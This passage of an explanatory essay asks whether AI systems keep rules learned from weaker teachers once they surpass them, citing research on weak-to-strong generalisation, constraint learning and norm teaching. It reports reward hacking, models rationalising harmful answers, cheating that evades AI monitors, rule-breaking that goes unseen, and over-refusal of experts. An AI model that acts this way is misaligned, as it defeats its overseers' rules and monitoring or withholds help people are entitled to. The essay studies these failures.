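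This could happen with real safety rules. In one simulated maze, demonstrators could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration. The learner reached the goal every time, and every action it took exceeded the demonstrators' limit. Li and colleagues say this set-up reflects real situations in which people give demonstrations under restricted control "for safety and reliability". If such a limit were there to prevent injuries, a learner like this one would become faster by breaking a safety rule.

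A policy that cloned the demonstrators' actions also failed to keep to the limit, exceeding it 69% of the time, and it reached the goal in only 12% of attempts.

Designers cannot tell from the recordings which limits are rules, like the car's speed limit, and which are handicaps, like its weak engine. They have to find out some other way, then encode the rules as penalties before they let the learner look for faster movements.

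### Does a strong model copy its supervisors' mistakes?

Sometimes performance can't be scored by time or against an answer key, and people who are bad at the task have to provide all the labels. A strong model trained on those labels might use its own knowledge to outperform these people, or it might learn to reproduce their errors.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with a weak language model in the place of the people. The weak model labelled examples, and a strong model trained on nothing but those labels. The researchers measured how much of the difference between the two it recovered:

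$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels}-\text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model scores 75% with weak labels and 90% with correct ones, it has recovered half the gap.

The strong models nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest models often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles they recovered almost nothing when the supervisor was very weak. The models did worst at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to learning what people object to. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task.

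The strong models copied some mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues also tried an extra training term that rewards the student for keeping its own predictions when they conflict with the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

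Later work has tried to explain why students don't simply imitate their teachers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and reach 75%, and explores differences in what the two know as a possible explanation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other proposed reasons: the student has more capacity, its training discourages complicated solutions, or training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. According to *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a strong model cannot overcome its supervisor's systematic bias without prior training. The paper supports this with theory and tests on hundreds of saved versions of language models.

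Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the clearest account of which errors get through, though only for linear learners. They split the supervisor's error e into a part Pe that the student can represent and a part Qe that it cannot. In the simplest case, the average squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor: }\|Pe\|^2+\|Qe\|^2\qquad\qquad \text{student: }A+\|Pe\|^2$$

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student filters out Qe and inherits all of Pe. In one of their examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another, depending only on whether the student can represent their largest errors.

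If this carries over to larger models, the newcomer's occasional slips are relatively harmless, because they follow no pattern that a student could learn. But a student would fully learn her belief that the paved path is closed to visitors, because that is a simple pattern. Li and Cai prove that disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ but not which errors they share, so designers need some labels from a reliable source.

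The student can also make mistakes of its own. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, tested this on judgements about which of two answers is less harmful. A weak model learned from human judgements and then labelled new pairs for a strong one. The researchers measured what share of the strong model's errors were confident ones on pairs where the weak model had been unsure. That share was between 0.2% and 4% when the strong model learned by imitating the answers the weak model preferred, and between 1.9% and 45.7% when it learned by reinforcement learning. The study covered only eight combinations of method and data, all with Llama models, so the range is more informative than any single figure. These errors are worrying for prohibitions because the weak supervisor can't help find them.

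The highest recovery so far came from methods that AI agents invented. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on pairs of chatbot answers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% on the same problem within five days, for about $18,000. One of their methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how likely the weak supervisor is to be wrong about each pair, partly from the strong model's existing predictions, and corrects the labels before training.

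The models were small, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. When Wen and colleagues tried that label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The larger model's judgments about the pairs were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they had not found the right way to elicit them.

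Several of these methods let the strong model override its supervisor's labels. That helps when the labels are wrong about something the model has already learned, such as whether a sentence is positive or a chess move is good. But a model cannot have learned a rule about one particular lawn from general training. If the newcomer labels a crossing as forbidden, and the model is confident that people may walk on grass, a training term that rewards its confidence could teach it to ignore her label. Designers could use these methods only for labels about skill, and train the cost model on labels about rules without them. The cost model would then also learn her mistaken rule about the paved path, and keep it until someone who knows the campus corrected it.

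## Do the prohibitions hold when the learner surpasses its teachers?

The parcel robot now reaches the library eight minutes faster than the newcomer who taught it to keep off the lawn. Suppose the university keeps improving it, with better sensors, a faster planner and eventually rotors. Its cost function stays the same, because the robot learned it from the objections of people watching a slower version on wheels.

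The rule can fail in three ways once the robot surpasses its teachers. The robot may have options that nobody had when people taught the rule, it may cause the forbidden result through permitted actions, or it may break the rule in a way that people no longer recognise.

### Options that nobody had

Before the upgrade, the newcomer labelled 500 of the robot's moves, and she rejected exactly those that put its wheels on the grass. Two different rules fit all her labels:

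$$c_1=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the robot touches the grass}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad c_2=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the robot is on or above the lawn}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The two rules always agree when the robot has wheels. With rotors, it can cross at a height of three metres, which has a cost of 0 under c₁ and 1 under c₂. Another 5,000 labels from the wheeled robot wouldn't settle which rule is right. A neural network could learn either one, depending on details of its training that nobody chose with flying in mind.

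The robot could ask the newcomer, but she has never thought about it either, and she can know the rule without knowing its purpose. If the rule is meant to protect newly sown grass, the robot may fly over it. If it is meant to keep the exam rooms beside the lawn quiet, flying is worse than driving.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes how a system can get around a ban. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. When the AI becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin, the programmers add a penalty for that. The AI turns to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug that is not on the banned list. The programmers forbid it to force any psychoactive drug on anyone, so it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, and then to run an advertising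 campaign for heroin. Each patch seems to work until the AI finds a new way around it.

The programmers replace the AI's goal U with U − P, where the penalty P covers the behaviour they saw. The penalty doesn't change whatever made that behaviour score well under U, so the best remaining option is often the most similar behaviour that P doesn't cover.

The wheeled robot could do the same:

| What the robot does | Minutes | Cost under "no wheels on the grass" | Harm to the grass |
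|---|---|---|---|
| Drives across the lawn | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Hands the parcel to a student, who runs across the lawn | 10.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Unrolls a mat and drives over it | 11 | 0 | Yes |
| Takes the paved path | 12 | 0 | No |

With the original ban, the robot hands its parcel to the student. If the university forbids that too, the robot uses the mat, and it takes the path only after a third ban. Making the rule a hard constraint doesn't help, because neither using the student nor using the mat violates it. A simpler robot that could neither talk to students nor carry a mat would have taken the path after the first ban, and its designers would have concluded that it had learned the rule.

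Arbital's article predicts this problem only when the system searches for whatever achieves its goal in a domain with too many options to list. Noughts and crosses has few enough options that designers could forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose. The designers must also lack an exact definition of what they want. Designers of a chess program have one, because the rules define checkmate.

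A commenter objected that "maximise this, except in the following bad ways" is such an unpromising design that sensible people will build something else. The reply was that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a large space of options, whatever their designers intend. Constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward subject to a learned cost, is close to the design the commenter dismissed. Arbital recommends approving a set of strategies instead of banning bad ones. Convex safe sets do roughly this, but they are overly cautious.

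### Norms that change as fast as the world

Readers raised this problem in 2019 under Rohin Shah's post proposing that AI systems learn norms. One asked Shah how worried he was that a goal-directed system would find the nearest unblocked strategy. Shah thought it was too early to say, but he considered such strategies very likely if the norms were fixed. He thought things might be fine if the norms evolved, though they would have to change at the same rate as the world.

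Another reader imagined an AI that follows human norms with superhuman skill. People may say what they like, and others encourage them to be interesting. There is a limit to how interesting a person can be, but an AI might compose something so interesting that it takes over the listener's mind. Shah saw this as another case where powerful AI changes technology quickly and norms may have to change quickly too.

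His condition is reasonable but hard to meet. If the robot finds two loopholes a month, and the university takes three months to notice and close each one, about six are open at any time. A robot that finds them ten times as fast leaves about sixty open unless the university also notices and closes them ten times as fast. Baronchelli (2023) points out in *Shaping New Norms for AI* that AI evolves much faster than norms usually form. Even one open loophole is enough to allow harm that nobody can undo.

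If norms changed faster, the case for learning from unskilled people would also be weaker. The newcomer could teach the robot about the lawn because the rule was old and widely known. If the university had only just changed the rule, she would know no more about it than the robot. The robot's behaviour may also influence the norm, since people who see it cross the lawn every day may come to think crossing is allowed.

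### Violations that people cannot see

Changing the norms quickly doesn't help if nobody notices the violations. Suppose the university forbids the robot to read people's letters, and the newcomer watches through the camera and objects whenever the robot tears open an envelope. A later model has a scanner that can read through paper. It could read the letters to find out which are urgent and plan its round, and the newcomer wouldn't notice because every envelope would still arrive sealed.

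Let G be what the robot gains by reading a letter, F the penalty when someone objects, and q the chance that someone does. The expected benefit of breaking the rule is

$$G-qF$$

With G = 1 and F = 10, breaking the rule has a positive average reward whenever q is below 10%. Tearing open an envelope averages −8 if people notice 90% of torn envelopes, while scanning one averages +0.5 if they notice 5% of scans. The robot's training therefore discourages tearing and encourages scanning, although both break the rule.

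*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that alignment training in general selects for this kind of conditional compliance. When a violation would be noticed, a system that always keeps a rule behaves identically to one that keeps it only in those cases, so rewards cannot favour the first. The paper concludes that such training cannot instil norms. That conclusion is too strong, because two policies with equal rewards may not be equally easy to learn, and "never read letters" is simpler than "read letters when nobody can tell". But the simpler policy loses that advantage once training rewards undetected violations.

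*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* proposes enforcing norms outside the training reward and outside anything the system can write to. For example, every scan could go into a log that the robot cannot edit, or the robot could have a scanner that cannot focus inside an envelope. The newcomer supplies the rule, but someone who understands scanners has to build these safeguards.

Weak-to-strong training helps little here, because teachers who never object to scanning make a consistent error, which a strong student is likely to learn.

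### Limits that depend on the demonstrator's brakes

A limit can also fail to transfer even when people recognise every violation and the learner looks for no loopholes. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) asked what a learner recovers when it infers a constraint from safe demonstrations.

Take a car driving towards a wall. The *failure set* contains the states in which the car has hit the wall. A car that is 10 metres away at 20 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. The *backward reachable tube* contains the failure set and all the states from which failure is inevitable. If the car can only brake, with a deceleration a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop from speed v. At a distance x from the wall, it is therefore in the tube when

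$$x<\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A driver who never hits the wall never enters the tube either, since she would then hit the wall. Her recordings are the same whether she is avoiding the wall or avoiding the whole tube, so a learner cannot tell which. The method that Qadri and colleagues analysed compares how often an unconstrained learner and the demonstrator visit each state:

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)}$$

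Here ρ is the visit frequency. The cost is infinite in any state that the learner visits and the demonstrator never does. If the demonstrations cover every state outside the tube, the states with infinite cost are exactly those in the tube.

The tube depends on the car:

| Car | Deceleration | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Highest safe speed 30 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-braking | 4 m/s² | 50 m | 15.5 m/s |
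| Fast-braking | 8 m/s² | 25 m | 21.9 m/s |

A fast-braking car that learns its limit from a slow-braking one has to start slowing down 50 metres from the wall, although it could wait until 25. Every stop takes 1.25 seconds longer than necessary. The learned limit is too strict because it reflects the demonstrator's weaker brakes as well as the real prohibition, "don't hit the wall".

In the other direction, the result depends on how the learner uses the limit. Suppose a filter in the slow-braking car intervenes only when the car is about to enter a state that the fast-braking car had to avoid. The filter does not intervene at 30 metres and 20 metres per second, but even if the car brakes fully from there, it hits the wall at about 45 km/h. The limit is therefore too loose for this kind of filter. A slow-braking car that plans ahead based on its own braking ability will start braking at 50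 metres to stay out of the forbidden states, and it will stop safely. Qadri and colleagues assume this kind of planning, so they do not predict a limit that is too loose.

They write that a limit learned from a moderately agile machine makes a less agile one too cautious. This doesn't follow if the more agile machine can do everything the less agile one can, as in their experiments. Any manoeuvre that keeps the less agile machine safe would also keep the more agile one safe, so the manoeuvre never passes through a state that the learned limit forbids.

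The experiments used two versions of a simulated car that drove around a circular obstacle. One version could change speed and turn about twice as fast as the other. Trained programs that knew where the obstacle was provided about 200 demonstrations for each version. The forbidden regions that the learner inferred resembled the tubes the researchers had computed, and the less agile car had the larger tube.

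Low skill can have much the same effect as weak brakes. At 20 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before braking, so she needs 55 metres to stop even in the fast-braking car. Unskilled demonstrators also fail to visit many safe states. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, built a safety filter on the tube result. They note that if the expert strays from the behaviour the method expects, the learner treats the safe states the expert skipped as forbidden.

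Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a limit from each of several machines with different abilities and forbidding only the states that all the limits forbid. With the two cars, this gives the fast-braking car's limit, and adding more agile cars would move the limit closer to the wall. The method needs at least one highly capable demonstrator, and any demonstrator who sometimes breaks the rule would remove real prohibitions.

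### The letter and the spirit

Designers can at least say exactly what must not happen with the wall, but many everyday rules are harder to state. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, give the example of a plate of cookies with a sign that reads "Take One". Each visitor takes one cookie, and then the host takes back the plate with the rest. The host has followed the letter of the rule. Arnold and Scheutz use "the spirit of a norm" to mean the unstated purposes and limits that guide how people apply the norm when circumstances change.

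A robot can violate the spirit of a prohibition without trying to get around it. Arnold and Scheutz mention a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped on the kerb ramp at a crossing and blocked a person in a wheelchair. Following the spirit of a prohibition can also require breaking its letter, as when a driver at a red light has to move because a truck is about to hit her car from behind.

They argue that a learner cannot learn the spirit of a norm from praise and blame alone, which show that people objected but not why. They also doubt that human feedback on language models would produce more than gradual improvement, and ask whether 100 or 1,000 examples would be enough to teach "show her some respect". The example of the drone over the lawn supports their argument, since even 5,500 labels ruled out neither of two rules. But language models also learn from text in which people explain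 and argue about rules, so praise and blame are not their only evidence.

Understanding a norm well may even make it easier to evade, because a system that can work out when a rule has exceptions can also work out excuses for breaking it. Arnold and Scheutz cite a 1957 paper by the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza on how delinquents justify themselves, for instance by saying that nobody was hurt or that a higher loyalty came first.

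### Giving the reason as well as the rule

If the gardener explains that the university has just sown the grass, the robot can rule out c₂, which it could not do from 5,500 labels. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) found a similar benefit in image recognition. Classifiers trained on a few pictures with explanations generalised better, and could apply the reasons they had learned to new sets of pictures.

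To test how reasons affect a language model, Anthropic used Model Spec Midtraining, which trains the model on documents about its rules before showing it examples. In one experiment, Anthropic trained two models on documents that gave different reasons for preferring certain cheeses, affordability for one model and support for America for the other. It then trained both on the same examples of cheese preferences, and each generalised towards the value it had been taught. According to a summary in a later paper, explaining the values behind a set of rules also made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules to justify breaking them.

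In separate work on Claude, Anthropic found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and that teaching the model to explain why some actions were better was among the most effective methods. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that, on a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training on responses that included ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%.

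OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026 when it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to teach these values and will share the results later. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

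Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes the Spec's longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. A new passage tells the model not to get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action, which would rule out handing the parcel to the student. The Spec also warns against the opposite error of privately deciding what someone "really" wants and acting on that. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several principles support the same answer. Like the labels from the wheeled robot, such examples don't show which principle should decide a hard case.

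Unskilled teachers often don't know the reasons for the rules they teach. The Awá have no practical reason for avoiding bright feathers on arrows, and the newcomer may only be guessing that the lawn rule protects new grass. A wrong guess can do harm. If the real reason is noise, a robot that believes the newcomer's guess will start crossing the lawn once the grass has grown.

### When training rewards breaking the rule

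Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether giving a model reasons for its rules makes the rules more resistant to later training against them. They taught an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters a "constitution" of five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. One version gave only the rules. Another said the model must follow them because the constitution assigned them. A third derived the other rules from American interests. The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

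The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then, and by 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original's. A constitution without the rule against harm slowed the rise about as much, so the rule did not cause the slowdown. The reason given in the constitution made little difference.

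This does not contradict Anthropic's findings. Reasons seem to help a model apply a rule to new cases, but that is different from keeping the rule when training rewards breaking it. The reasons were also strange. The third constitution's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which is not why most people object to harm. The model might have kept the rule longer if it had been given a better reason.

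The models' written reasoning did change. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution wrote that their rules did not apply, in one case because the weapon was small. The original model did this for 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. The models with a constitution had kept their rules but learned to find exceptions to them, much like the delinquents Sykes and Matza described.

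Khursheed and colleagues also trained models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on a set of problems that a model can pass only by cheating or by writing code for the particular test. The models with a constitution learned to cheat too, and AI monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. Some of the earlier training survived, because the models with a constitution still cheated less on simple writing tasks with a flawed grading rule, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful".

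Khursheed and colleagues mention similar reasoning outside such experiments, in a Claude model that kept attacking real computer systems because it argued that they were simulated. A rule against attacking real targets doesn't stop a model that decides its target isn't real. OpenAI tries to address this in its revised document. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise.

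### Limits that forbid harmless work

Limits can also be too broad, and such limits hold the learner back more as it improves. In the earlier parcel example, the robot made 2 fewer deliveries an hour because of the demonstrators' low skill. If a better robot could safely make 20, the same limit of 4 would prevent 16 of them.

In chatbots, this failure is called *over-refusal*. A simple measure is

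$$\text{over-refusal rate}=\frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

The average over-refusal rate can hide a heavy burden on experts. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmless requests, of which 200 come from toxicologists. It refuses half of the toxicologists' requests and 1% of the others. That makes 100 + 98 = 198 refusals, an over-refusal rate of about 2%, which looks acceptable even though the rate for toxicologists is 50%.

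Lay raters could easily produce this pattern. Someone who has never worked in a poisons unit sees a question about lethal doses as a threat. If the same people write the harmless requests for the test, they will probably leave out the ones that toxicologists ask, and the measured rate will be even lower. A fair test needs requests from people who work in the field.

Limits inferred for robots can be even broader. When Zhang and colleagues' network rejected every step in its test recordings, about half of those steps broke no rule.

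Teaching a model rules does not necessarily make it less knowledgeable. Khursheed and colleagues found that their models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge fell after the first stage of training but nearly recovered by the end. However, a model can still refuse to answer a toxicologist's question even when it knows the answer.

Restricting the grounds for refusal is one way to limit over-refusal. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* announced an earlier version of the Model Spec and said the document was meant to cover every reason a model should refuse. If the list is complete, a model has no grounds to refuse a request merely because it looks unusual. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules in the new version are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

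Another approach is to let the system make exceptions. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023) argues that responsible agents must respect norms but also deviate from them when following them blindly would make things worse. Arnold and Scheutz describe a bystander who sees a truck about to hit a distracted pedestrian. A robot that had learned never to push people would let the truck hit the pedestrian.

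But a chatbot that reasons its way to an exception for a toxicologist can also reason that a weapon is too small to matter. So it is safer if people approve the exceptions and the chatbot only applies them. The newcomer can supply the general rule against helping with poisonings, and toxicologists can mark which questions are part of their work. The hospital can then confirm who is asking, so the chatbot doesn't have to take a stranger's word.
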